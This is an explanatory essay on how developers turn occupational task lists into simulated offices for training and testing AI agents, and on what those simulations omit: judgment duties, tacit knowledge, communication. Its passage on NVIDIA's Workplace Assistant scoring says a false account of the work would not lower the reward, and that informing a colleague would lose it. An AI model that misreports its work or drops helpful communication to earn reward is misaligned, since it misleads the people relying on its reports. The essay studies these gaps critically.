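# What Simulated Workplaces Leave Out of the Jobs They Train AI Agents to Do

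## How a job becomes a simulated workplace

A simulated workplace is software that imitates the systems, files and people of a job, so that an AI agent can practise there and its developers can test it. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads a request, searches a mailbox or edits a spreadsheet, looks at the result, and continues until it finishes or runs out of steps. Developers first built simulated environments for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Office work came later. Barber and Denain, who collected the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, reported that it was a major growth area in early 2026. Typical exercises were filing an expense report or updating customer records.

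Many builders start from a list of occupational tasks. Job analysts, who systematically study what a job consists of and what it demands of the worker, have long held that such a list misses much of a job. How much of the rest an AI agent encounters in training depends on how builders turn the list into a finished simulation. Following one job through that process is the easiest way to see this.

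### From an occupation to a list of tasks

The usual source for the list is O*NET, the US government's database describing occupations by tasks, work activities, skills, work styles and working conditions. It covers 923 occupations and holds more than 19,000 task statements, each a one-sentence description of something workers in an occupation do. O*NET groups these statements into more than 2,000 detailed work activities, which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information". Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. According to the database's *Task Statements* file, a statement is "core" if it has a relevance of at least 67 percent and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, and supplemental otherwise.

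Administrative assistants are a convenient example because they already do so much of their work in software. O*NET's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive* lists about 30 tasks for an occupation with 1.9 million US employees. Maintaining calendars, entering information into databases and managing email are easy to simulate, but greeting visitors and dispensing supplies are not. A simulation built only from the task statements also omits the work styles the entry describes, such as cooperation, and the working conditions, such as daily face-to-face discussion.

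Builders also have reasons to be selective about tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates 17,951 pairs of occupation and task for how well an agent could learn them by trial and error. It rules out any task that fundamentally requires a body, and one of its ratings covers how easily software can copy the setting. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of training environments for agents that operate computers, maps groups of occupations to the mock applications it builds and assigns more applications to occupations that use more software. Both works show the list of tasks narrowing before anyone writes an exercise, though neither shows what the large laboratories choose in private.

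### Writing the work and building the office

The task statement "Maintain scheduling and event calendars" doesn't specify a calendar, a meeting or a person waiting for an answer. Someone has to turn it into a specific request with specific files, and the obvious people to ask are those who do the job. OpenAI had experienced professionals write the tasks for GDPval, its benchmark of economically valuable work. The San Francisco startup Plato pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*.

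Professionals are expensive, though. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and several groups now use software to write the tasks instead. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline. A language model takes an occupation's duties from O*NET and searches the public web for real documents that suit them. It then writes companion files, an ordinary workplace request and a rubric, which lists dozens of scoring criteria with different weights. An independent agent attempts the task. A model scores the attempt on each criterion, and the pipeline traces every shortfall to the agent, the task or the rubric. If the task or rubric is at fault, the pipeline rewrites it and runs the attempt again. If the same criterion is still defective after three rounds, the pipeline discards the task. Zhu and colleagues made 20,000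 tasks in 65 occupations this way.

When a request refers to something the files do not contain, the pipeline treats it as a defect and removes it. These repairs also remove an ordinary part of office work, in which an assistant notices that an attachment is missing and asks for it.

Builders recreate the office's software by cloning commercial applications or writing simpler stand-ins. A website replica costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product as complex as the chat program Slack. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many clones are too buggy to be useful. To fill the clones with believable material, some vendors license the records of real companies. The Paris startup OOAK has agreements with about 70 organisations, according to Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*. Its software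 replaces each real name with one substitute, used consistently across emails, project tickets and file metadata, so that a decision can still be traced from one tool to the next.

*AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) starts from a business scenario, generates a company with its software services, tables and starting data, and only then derives tasks from it. It also writes rules that span several services, such as requiring a record in one system after an event in another. The simulated software does not enforce these rules. An agent may find them in the company's documents, and a hidden check on the database later determines whether it complied. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 environments across 14 industries and 50 countries, and trained on 43,300 task instances drawn from them.

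Builders add simulated people last, and some simulations have none. When a customer or colleague has to answer, builders commonly use a second language model to play that person, with instructions about who the person is, what they want and what they will reveal if asked. Barber and Denain noted growing interest in these multi-turn exchanges.

### From a score to a changed model

An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from a starting state to a score, after which the simulation resets. This suits work that ends at delivery. *Work Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), also describes responsibility that continues after delivery, because somebody must still approve the result or a later event sends it back. Such responsibility is hard to represent in a simulation that resets as soon as it produces a score.

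Developers run the same task many times because a model's choices vary from run to run. In reinforcement learning, a training program then uses the scores to adjust the numbers inside the model, making what it did in high-scoring runs more likely and what it did in low-scoring runs less likely. The model gets no explanation of why a run scored well.

Jeong and Yoon used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a model's attempts at the same task. Suppose a model attempts a task eight times, succeeding twice and failing six times, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.25. In the plainest version of the method, each success gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and training adjusts the model according to those credits. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every credit is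 zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Builders therefore want tasks that the model passes some of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and developers may discard a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent.

The same logic applies to everything else an agent might do in an episode. If warning a colleague about a mistake does not affect the score, training does not consistently reinforce such warnings.

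Imitation is the main alternative. WorkGenesis trained its model to copy recorded runs of another model, GLM-5.2, and used its rubrics to repair the tasks. This training raised the share of tasks the model solved at the first attempt on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional assignments, from 13.4 to 25.2 percent.

### One episode from start to score

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a small simulated office called Workplace Assistant. It has five databases (email, calendar, analytics, project management and customer records), a read-only company directory, and 27 tools for searching and changing data. NVIDIA's *Generating Training Data* shows how to produce requests for the agent with software, so they need not come from professionals.

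One example in NVIDIA's *About Workplace Assistant* could come from any administrative assistant's morning. The agent starts with standing instructions: it is Thursday 30 November 2023, one minute to midnight, and meetings must not start before 9am or end after 6pm. Then comes the request. "John is taking over all of Akira's leads that are interested in software", it begins, a lead being a potential customer, and it goes on to ask for their reassignment in the customer database. The reference solution has six tool calls:

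1. Look up Akira's email address in the directory.
2. Look up John's.
3. Search the customer database for leads that belong to Akira and have software as their product interest. Three come back.
4. Put John's address on the first of the three records.
5. Do the same for the second.
6. Do the same for the third.

The limit is six tool-calling steps, so an agent that makes one call at a time has none to spare for a second look.

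NVIDIA's *Resources Server Implementation* explains that scoring works by replay. The program opens two fresh copies of the office, runs the agent's calls in one and the reference calls in the other, and then compares five tables: emails, calendar events, analytics plots, project tasks and customer records. The reward is 1 if all five match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA compares final states instead of sequences of calls so that an agent that searched in a different order, or made a mistake and recovered, can still earn the full reward.

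The scoring program ignores the agent's written reply, so a false account of the work does not lower the reward. If the agent emailed John to tell him about the three new leads, which most offices would consider polite, its reward would fall from 1 to 0 because the email table would have a row that the reference run lacks.

### Who builds these environments, and who can see them

The business attracted a lot of money in 2026. Plato raised $16 million in October for its copies of jobs in customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms with their code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, announced $40 million in July, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Mercor, an established supplier of training data, bought the environment builder Deeptune the same month,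 as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. micro1 committed the largest sum, $1 billion over twelve months to buy and license company data, with capital from Citi and Hercules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*. micro1's announcement listed "exceptions that require judgment" among the things real operations involve. OOAK, with about 30 staff, put its annualised revenue above $100 million, a figure extrapolated from two months. These deals and revenue figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't show what the environments contain.

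There is a strong case for simulating work. An agent that learns by trial and error makes many errors, and in a copy like Plato's they affect no real money or records. Developers can also reset the copy, run the same morning hundreds of times and compare the outcomes. Training in simulations also carries over to other tasks. After reinforcement learning in AgentMercury's environments, a small 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.3 to 15.7 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of business workflows that Jeong and Yoon had not built the environments around. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 45.9 to 56.0. The business gain was uneven, with the score in one of eight areas falling from 9.2 to 5.6.

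EnterpriseOps-Gym is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. The same simulation could also be used for training, where the score is used to change the model rather than to inform people. How the score is used affects how much care each task receives. The environment vendor Mechanize, in *how bad data teaches models to write*, points out that reinforcement learning needs far more examples than a human researcher does, so laboratories buy training environments cheaply and in bulk and spend more per test case on evaluations. An employee at one vendor told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

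Outsiders rarely see the environments used for training. OOAK does not name its customers, and laboratories tell data vendors little, because a request for a particular kind of record could reveal where a laboratory is trying to improve. Exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones, and vendors often cannot tell what the buyer does with them. The main evidence about privately bought environments therefore comes from published benchmarks, whose tasks and scoring rules can be inspected, and a few open training sets such as NVIDIA's and AgentMercury's. Benchmarks support only a loose inference about training: if builders take more care over benchmark tasks than over cheaper training tasks, a duty missing from the former is probably missing from the latter. But an environment made from licensed company records may contain things that no public benchmark has, and Plato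 reports checking whether an agent followed the rules along the way as well as whether it got the right result.

### The four states of a duty

Job analysts and researchers who study expertise have names for much of what a task list leaves out. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that skilled workers use but do not, or cannot, put into words, such as an assistant's sense of which caller the director will want to speak to at once. Contextual performance is behaviour that keeps an organisation working but is not part of the core task, such as helping, volunteering and raising concerns. A judgment duty is a responsibility to decide whether to act as well as how, including whether to check, refuse, escalate or report.

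A simulation can partly include such things. In any simulation, a duty is in one of four states, and the episode with Akira's leads has an example of each.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | The scoring program examines the result directly | Moving the three leads to John |
| Needed but not scored | The agent cannot finish without it, but the scoring program does not examine it | Looking up the two email addresses |
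| Present but not needed | The simulation contains it, but this task never calls for it | Keeping meetings between 9am and 6pm |
| Absent | Nothing in the simulation lets the duty arise | Hearing from Akira that one customer should stay put, and acting on it |

Akira has an email address, but no one would answer a question sent to it. Whether a rule is scored can depend on the task. A request for a meeting at seven in the evening would make the rule on hours a scored duty if the reference solution leaves the calendar unchanged.

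Finding the state of each duty takes a series of checks. They roughly follow the order in which the simulated workplace is built, because a duty left out of the task list is unlikely to appear later in the rubric. The first check compares the task list with the whole job. The next ones cover the knowledge that experts do not state, the supplied materials, the simulated colleagues and the score, and then the worker's duties to check, refuse, escalate and report.

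## Comparing the task list with the whole job

An administrative assistant reading O*NET's list of about 30 tasks would recognise the job and could probably add to the list. Some of the additions would already be in O*NET's database, and a builder who dropped them when choosing what to simulate can recover them there. Others would be things O*NET never recorded, which only people who do the job can supply.

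### How O*NET writes and rates its tasks

O*NET took its first task lists from an older government reference work, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. According to *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), the US National Research Council's review of O*NET, the developers began with a trial of 80 occupations. They extracted 7 to 30 critical tasks per occupation from the *Dictionary*, then asked people in those jobs to rate the tasks and write in any that were missing.

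Staff now write and revise the statements mainly from internet sources, which the O*NET Center considers quicker, more manageable and cheaper than surveying workers. But the programme also collects suggestions from job holders and occupational experts, and uses them to decide whether an occupation needs new tasks, according to *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025).

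A worker marks each task on the list as relevant or not, then rates the relevant ones for frequency on a seven-point scale and for importance on a five-point scale. In 2010, for about three-quarters of occupations, the programme sampled businesses and then employees within them. It aimed for at least 45 people per task list and got about 100 on average. For occupations whose workers are hard to find this way, it sampled experts from professional associations' lists and aimed for at least 20 questionnaires.

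Two later steps trim the result. During data cleaning, the programme looks for respondents whose answers differ from everyone else's. The National Research Council says this could flag a worker who calls fewer than half of the tasks relevant and rates few of them highly. That worker may have misread the form, or may have a job that really differs from the list. The programme also drops tasks that too few respondents call relevant. The cut-off rose from 10 to 25 percent with release 29.0, according to the O*NET Center's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The new rule affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations with new ratings in that release. Dropping a task that one worker in five performs makes sense when describing a national occupation, but it's a serious omission if everyone at the simulated employer performs that task.

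### Rating errors, averages and old data

Specialists disagree about who should do the rating. The psychologist R. J. Harvey told the National Academies panel that job holders are "among the least-credible sources of job analysis ratings". The sociologist Michael Handel told the same panel that nobody knows a job better than the people doing it. The research that the National Research Council reviewed partly supports both views. Job holders rate concrete things such as tasks fairly reliably, but they rate abstract things such as abilities and personality traits less reliably.

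Builders of simulated workplaces mostly use O*NET's task statements, which are the reliable part. But the closest O*NET comes to covering judgment duties is its items on integrity, dependability and the seriousness of a mistake, which are more abstract and less reliable. The panel thought job holders might exaggerate the seriousness of mistakes in their answers.

Handel (2016), in *The O*NET content model*, strongly criticizes the abstract items. Many of them bundle several ideas into one question, and the examples that mark points on the scales can be bizarre. For speaking skill, the example for level 6 out of 7 is arguing a case before the US Supreme Court. Only about 1.75 percent of average ratings on scales of this type reach 5.5. The task questionnaire has no such examples, so the criticism of them doesn't apply to the task ratings.

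O*NET publishes one mean rating per task and occupation, on the assumption, as Handel puts it, that variation within an occupation is measurement error. Suppose half of the assistants who perform a task rate its importance at 5 and the other half rate it at 1. The mean is 3.0, just enough for a "core" task, and the same as if everyone had answered 3. The published standard deviations would show the split, but O*NET does not release individual answers, so researchers cannot tell who gave which rating or which tasks go together in one person's job.

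The programme's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) explains that the estimates are meant to help users tell occupations apart, and may miss finer differences in how the same job varies between industries. An assistant in a primary school therefore has the same task list as one in a construction company.

The data also age. In 2010 the average O*NET entry was 2.59 years old, and just over 5 percent of occupations had gone five years or more without an update. The August 2026 release added new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to the O*NET Center's *What's New?* (2026), but the topics O*NET asks about change more slowly. A report announced on the same page proposes adding remote work, digital collaboration and electronic performance monitoring, all of which have been part of office work for years. O*NET also collects no data on what its designers called organisational context, meaning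 features of the employer rather than the occupation.

O*NET's defenders have good replies to much of this. The National Research Council concluded that the database is "used and useful", and called it a set of building blocks that users must complete for themselves. It also knew of no close substitute. Even Handel praises the sampling, because employers identify who works in which occupation, which is more accurate than asking people in a household survey, and because the samples cover rare occupations well. Handel also matched O*NET scores to the wages of about 223,000 people and found that about 40 percent of the measures had correlations above 0.30, which would be unlikely if the ratings were just noise.

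Sanchez and Levine (2000) ask in the title of their article whether accuracy or "consequential validity", meaning what happens when people use the data, is the better standard for job analysis. O*NET's task lists do well by the second standard when used for careers advice, because a school-leaver who picks a job from an incomplete list will learn the rest from colleagues in the first few weeks. An agent trained on the same list has no such period of learning unless somebody builds one, so the same omission can matter a great deal in a simulation.

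### Whether a job can be split into tasks

A more basic objection is that even a perfectly accurate task list would miss how the tasks connect. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, cite a 1986 analysis by R. E. Wood that traces a task's complexity to the number of steps, how the steps depend on one another, and how much changes during the work. They measure only the number of steps, because a written task description seldom shows the other two.

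O*NET's statements have the same limitation. Keeping the calendar and managing email are separate lines on the assistant's list. In an office, an email saying that a visitor's train is late can lead the assistant to move the meeting, cancel the room booking and warn the two people who were about to walk over. A builder could write an excellent exercise for each line without including that sequence.

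Some builders combine several of a job's listed tasks into one. Most tasks in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark involve several O*NET tasks. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied, 32.6 percent of tasks require four or more distinct skills, while 27.0 percent require just one. Tasks written by people tend to combine more skills than tasks generated by software.

This restores connections within an assignment but not between assignments, because the simulation resets after each one. So splitting a job into tasks is a reasonable way to list and sample its work, but it misses duties that consist of keeping one piece of work in mind while doing another, which make up much of what people value in a good assistant.

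### How GDPval chose its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows in unusual detail how a builder gets from occupations to a finished set of tasks. It began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. From each sector it took up to five "predominantly digital" occupations, choosing those with the largest total wages, for a total of 44.

To decide which occupations were digital, they had the language model GPT-4o label every O*NET task of an occupation as digital or not. They weighted each task by the average of its frequency, importance and relevance ratings, after dividing each rating by its maximum (7, 5 and 100 respectively). An occupation qualified if its digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of the total weight. Up to 40 percent of the weighted work in a qualifying occupation can therefore be non-digital, and the benchmark leaves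 it out.

The weights also favour routine tasks. For example, suppose every worker calls two tasks relevant. A minor but constant task, with a frequency of 7 and an importance of 2.5, gets a weight of (1 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83. A vital but very rare task, with a frequency of 1 and an importance of 5, gets (0.14 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.71. GDPval used the weights only to choose occupations, but a builder who used them to choose tasks would rank the minor task above the vital one.

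Professionals then wrote the tasks. OpenAI required them to have at least four years of experience, and they averaged 14. It accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work. The writers labelled their requests with the O*NET tasks they covered. A model screened the submissions and flagged any that did not mainly involve a computer, seemed to take only five minutes or had no files attached. At least three people reviewed every task, and a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a fellow professional could complete it with the context provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, with at least 30 per occupation, and each takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them.

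These rules are sensible for a test of substantial, finished work, but they exclude the five-minute tasks with no attached files that fill much of an assistant's morning.

Patwardhan and colleagues say they also excluded physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. For the assistant, excluding personal information removes staff records and most travel bookings, and excluding proprietary software removes any system the firm built for itself. Excluding communication removes chasing a manager for a signature and much of the rest of the day's work. The requests are also precisely specified and allow a single response, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the context.

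How much of the work the tasks touch depends on how finely the work is divided. The public tasks touch 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63 percent), but 208 of the 1,470 specific task statements that the researchers counted (14 percent). The full task set presumably touches more.

OpenAI scored the public tasks by showing professionals a model's work and a human expert's work, unlabelled, and asking which was better. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Developers have since replaced all the models tested, but the limits on what such a score can mean still apply. Human graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, so small differences between models deserve little weight. A model that reaches parity has matched experts at answering a complete request. The comparison was not designed to test whether the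 model would have found out what was needed in the first place, or told the requester that the whole idea was a mistake.

### Where the benchmarks cluster

One benchmark can leave out management or phone calls without much harm if others cover them. Wang and colleagues checked whether other benchmarks do, using 43 agent benchmarks with a total of 72,342 tasks.

The researchers built two maps from O*NET. One divides 23 job families into occupations and then tasks. The other groups O*NET's 41 general work activities, which the researchers call skills, under four headings such as "mental processes" and "interacting with others". They sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks in all. GPT-5 then assigned each task to every branch where it belonged on the two maps. It found a valid place for 91.2 percent of tasks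 on the map of job families and 95.5 percent on the map of skills. In a manual check of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to support the large gaps reported below, but not to rank benchmarks that differ by a point or two.

Computing and mathematics employs 7.6 percent of US workers and accounts for by far the most benchmark tasks. A lack of digital work in other fields does not explain this imbalance. The researchers estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, yet management supplies 1.4 percent of the examples. Legal work is 70 percent digital and supplies 0.3 percent. Architecture and engineering is 71 percent digital and supplies 0.7 percent.

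Benchmark tasks are also unevenly spread across skills. Many involve "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", while very few involve "Interacting with Others", one of the four main headings. Wang and colleagues stress that the two favoured skills account for only 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when they weight workers by how important each skill is to their jobs. An equal share among the 41 skills would be 2.4 percent, so both are about as important as a typical skill. The imbalance arises because the benchmarks devote so many tasks to these two skills and so few to dealing with people.

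Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the first map (56.5 percent) and 35 of the 41 skills in the second (85.4 percent), but a single example is enough to count a branch as covered. The researchers warn that a task can be relevant to a kind of work without representing its real scope or context. Their method may also undercount in places, because they gave the model only the written instruction, which may not show that a task requires asking a colleague a question.

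Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to builders' preference for work that is easy to state and verify. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings Institution study, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) had a language model decide which of the 2,058 core O*NET tasks in 123 business, computing and management occupations a practical exam could test through text alone, without tools. Only 149 tasks, or 7 percent, qualified. Builders of simulated offices are far less constrained because they can supply tools and files, but if they start with what is easy to examine, they will still start with a small part of the job.

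### The Remote Labor Index

A builder can also skip the task list and collect work that somebody has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the benchmark was introduced. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

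That is a very large change in 13 months, and it is in work that people pay for. Paid projects also avoid some of O*NET's problems, because nobody has averaged them across employers or rewritten them as one-sentence statements.

Freelance projects are also a selective sample of work, however. To hire a freelancer, a client has to decide what is wanted, write a brief, gather the files and settle what counts as finished. Companies send out the work they can specify this way and keep the rest for employees. An assistant's job includes a few such projects, such as designing the programme for an annual conference, and a great deal that no one would advertise. Wang and colleagues mapped only nine of the index's projects, all they had, which is too few to judge its breadth. The index is more likely to differ from a whole job in the kind of responsibility involved. A score of 41.3 percent is strong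 evidence of how well an agent handles commissioned projects, but much weaker evidence of how well it would do a whole job.

### Whether skills carry over to the rest of the job

Developers can answer that a training list doesn't need to cover every duty. People who learn to write clear reports usually write better emails too, and a capable model may likewise handle duties it never practised. If so, much of the concern about task lists is misplaced.

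Some evidence supports the idea that what agents learn in training carries over to other work. Jeong and Yoon's small model, trained in generated companies, also improved on work outside them. The same few skills recur across many occupations, which is why the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study cover so many more skills than job families. The case is stronger for programming, because an agent that can write software can build its own tools for accounting or scheduling. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index would also be hard to explain if agents had learned only a fixed set of exercises, although we can't tell from the scores alone whether they reflect general ability or practice on similar projects.

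The evidence also shows that gains carry over unevenly, as Jeong and Yoon's did. When Wang and colleagues examined recorded runs from many benchmarks, agents did best at mental processes and producing output, and struggled with finding information and coordinating with others. Those runs predate the current models, which surely do better. Oddly, finding information is one of the two most heavily benchmarked skills. Either the extra attention helped less than one might expect, or the tasks under that label were harder.

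A larger problem is how researchers measure whether skills transfer. They train an agent on one set of tasks and test it on another, but whoever chose the second set usually had the same preference for complete requests and checkable results. Improvement on the second set shows that skills transfer between self-contained tasks. It is little evidence that the agent would notice a colleague has misunderstood a deadline, if neither set contains a colleague who could misunderstand one.

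A developer could test whether an omission matters by removing one kind of duty from training, such as asking for a missing document, and then testing the agent in episodes where it can't succeed without performing that duty. If the agent asks anyway, the omission did no harm and the developer doesn't need to change the task list. Until someone runs this test for a given duty, a high score on the listed tasks is a reason to expect competence in similar work, but little reason to expect the agent to perform that duty.

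### Signs of a badly drawn list

A reviewer can find most of the faults above without running an agent, by comparing the task list with the O*NET entry it came from and talking for an hour or two with people who do the job.

- Every entry ends in a file or a changed record. Real jobs include duties with no product, such as keeping an eye on a late delivery, and a list without any suggests that the builder chose by ease of scoring.
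- Other people appear only as recipients. O*NET's entry for administrative assistants does mention cooperation, so a list on which nobody ever answers back has lost something the source contained.
- Nothing on the list is rare. Sorting the original tasks by frequency and reading from the bottom will show whether the builder cut the annual audit along with the trivia.
- The builder reports coverage only for broad categories. "Twenty-six of 41 activities" and "14 percent of task statements" describe the same 220 GDPval tasks, and a buyer should ask for both figures, plus the number of examples behind each category.
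- The exercises could run in any order with the same results, which means that no piece of work ever affects another.
- Two people who hold the job at different employers cross out different lines. The list then describes an average that neither of them works in, and the builder has to decide whose job the simulation is meant to copy.
- The builder can't say what was left out. OpenAI published its exclusions for GDPval, and anyone considering an agent for a post can go through them one by one and ask how much of the post each removes. Without such a record, that person has to reconstruct the missing part of the job from scratch.

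## Looking for knowledge that experts use but do not state

A builder who asks people about their jobs will hear of many duties that O*NET left out, but those people can't describe everything they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do the same. An experienced administrative assistant may read a polite email and know that its sender is furious, without being able to say which words conveyed the anger.

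OpenAI deliberately left unstated expert knowledge out of GDPval, but builders of simulated workplaces more often omit it unintentionally, because they cannot list what experts never mentioned.

### Unsaid, bodily and shared knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because it seemed too obvious, it was a secret, or nobody asked. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among its members. Cycling through traffic requires collective knowledge as well as balance, because the rider has to know what other road users in that city expect.

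A simulated office can contain relational knowledge once someone has put it into words. If the director never takes calls before a board meeting, a builder can write that into the instructions for the simulated director. Somatic knowledge matters little in work that consists of emails and spreadsheets.

Collective knowledge is harder to simulate. Language models have learned many general conventions of office life from text, but each office also has its own, such as how long a reply can take before it seems rude, or whether "no rush" means no rush. These change as people come and go, so a builder can copy one office's conventions at one moment but can't easily simulate the group of people who keep revising them.

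### How much experts leave out

Some of the clearest measurements come from surgery, where researchers use cognitive task analysis, a set of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people notice and decide as they work.

For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, as each taught a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and mention every step and decision. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory, and an interviewer who had reviewed the films asked probing questions about what the surgeon had been thinking. From the interviews, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, such as how hard the surgeon can push the scope without causing harm.

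The researchers checked the filmed teaching against this list and found that the three surgeons had mentioned 61, 46 and 50 percent of the steps. The surgeons had explained how to carry out only 50, 30 and 26 percent of the steps, and had described 43, 25 and 38 percent of the decisions. The list came from the same three surgeons and a single analyst, so other experts might have produced a different one. A surgeon may also have skipped a decision because that day's patient didn't call for it.

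*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) deals with part of this problem by bringing in three more surgeons to help establish the reference list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. Three experts teaching it left out 71 percent of the clinical knowledge, 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions, though the last figure is based on only five decisions. In the later interviews, experts described 44 percent of all 46 items unprompted and 66 percent with prompting, so even a skilled interview with one expert missed about a third.

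*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of getting trauma surgeons to describe how to insert an emergency shunt into the artery of the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five described it with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one had a structured interview. The surgeons working from memory omitted nearly 70 percent of the necessary decisions. The structured interview gave a much fuller account, but some of the difference may be due to the surgeon, since only one was interviewed. The instruments helped people recall steps, which suggests that a builder should show experts a rough version of the simulated office before asking what it lacks.

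These studies are small and come from overlapping groups of researchers, and surgery is far more manual than office work, so it would be wrong to apply their percentages to an accountant. But in every study experts omitted most of the decisions, and desk work requires decisions just as surgery does.

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to practice. Once a skill becomes automatic, it no longer needs conscious attention, so the expert has less to report. The psychologist Gary Klein (2008) describes something similar in Navy commanders and nuclear plant operators, among others. They recognised the type of situation from experience, and that suggested what to do, without their generating and comparing several options. If asked why they rejected the alternatives, such experts may invent an answer on the spot.

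### Tests of what managers know

The psychologists Richard Wagner and Robert Sternberg tried to measure tacit knowledge in managers. Their tests describe a work situation, such as a dispute between two subordinates, and list several responses. The test-taker rates each response, and the score depends on how closely the ratings match a standard, usually the opinion of experts.

*Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) reviews the results. Scores correlated with salary in several studies and with performance ratings for bank managers. Beyond what an IQ test explained, scores accounted for 32 percent of the variation in business executives' performance on a managerial simulation and 4 to 6 percent of the variation in military leaders' effectiveness. Length of service predicted scores poorly, and in two studies people with more years in their job or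 organisation scored lower.

Sternberg and colleagues concluded that practical intelligence is a general ability separate from the intelligence that IQ tests measure. Gottfredson (2003), in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory*, argues that this conclusion rests on selective reporting and a few poorly documented studies in five occupations. *Use of Situational Judgment Tests to Predict Job Performance* suggests that the managers' test may have appeared unrelated to intelligence because the sample was Yale undergraduates, who differ too little in intelligence for a correlation to show.

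Gottfredson's criticism seems strong against the claim of a separate intelligence, but a builder needs only the weaker claim that people learn useful things at work that nobody teaches them. The dispute still affects how much to expect of a capable model. If general ability explains most of the scores, a strong model might pick up an office's unwritten rules quickly, but it would still need some experience of the office to learn them.

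The same review contrasts academic problems, which are well defined and have one right answer, with practical problems, which nobody has formulated and which lack necessary information. By this standard, NVIDIA's request to reassign Akira's leads is an academic problem, even though it is set in an office. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise what kind of problem they face without being told. In April 2026 the best model failed 72 percent of the tasks. Models typically extracted the data correctly and wrote in a professional tone, but answered the wrong question. Newer models may well do better, but training on problems that are already defined gives them little practice at recognising what the problem is.

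### The same gap in the task and the rubric

The professional who writes a task often writes its rubric too. Suppose the surgeon who described 25 percent of the decisions, or 4 of 16, had written a training exercise from that account. Both the exercise and its rubric would cover only those 4 decisions, so an agent could get the other 12 wrong and still earn full marks.

A reviewer from the same profession, like those who checked GDPval's tasks, may approve a task that leaves out this knowledge, because they supply it themselves without noticing. GDPval's scoring offers some protection, because an expert comparing two pieces of work can prefer one without being able to say why, whereas graders using a rubric can only give marks for what somebody wrote into it.

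Software that writes tasks can have the same problem. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 100 professional scenarios, from emergency triage to customs processing, by having a language model simulate the workplace. When the agent calls a tool, the model makes up a plausible reply based on its instructions and its knowledge of the field. A single pipeline writes the setting, the request, the tools, a solution plan and the rubric. Like WorkGenesis, it then tests the tasks and repairs or discards faulty ones. This testing can catch contradictions between the parts, but it is much less likely to catch the omission of a rule that practitioners follow and the pipeline's model has never encountered, because the rule would be missing from every part.

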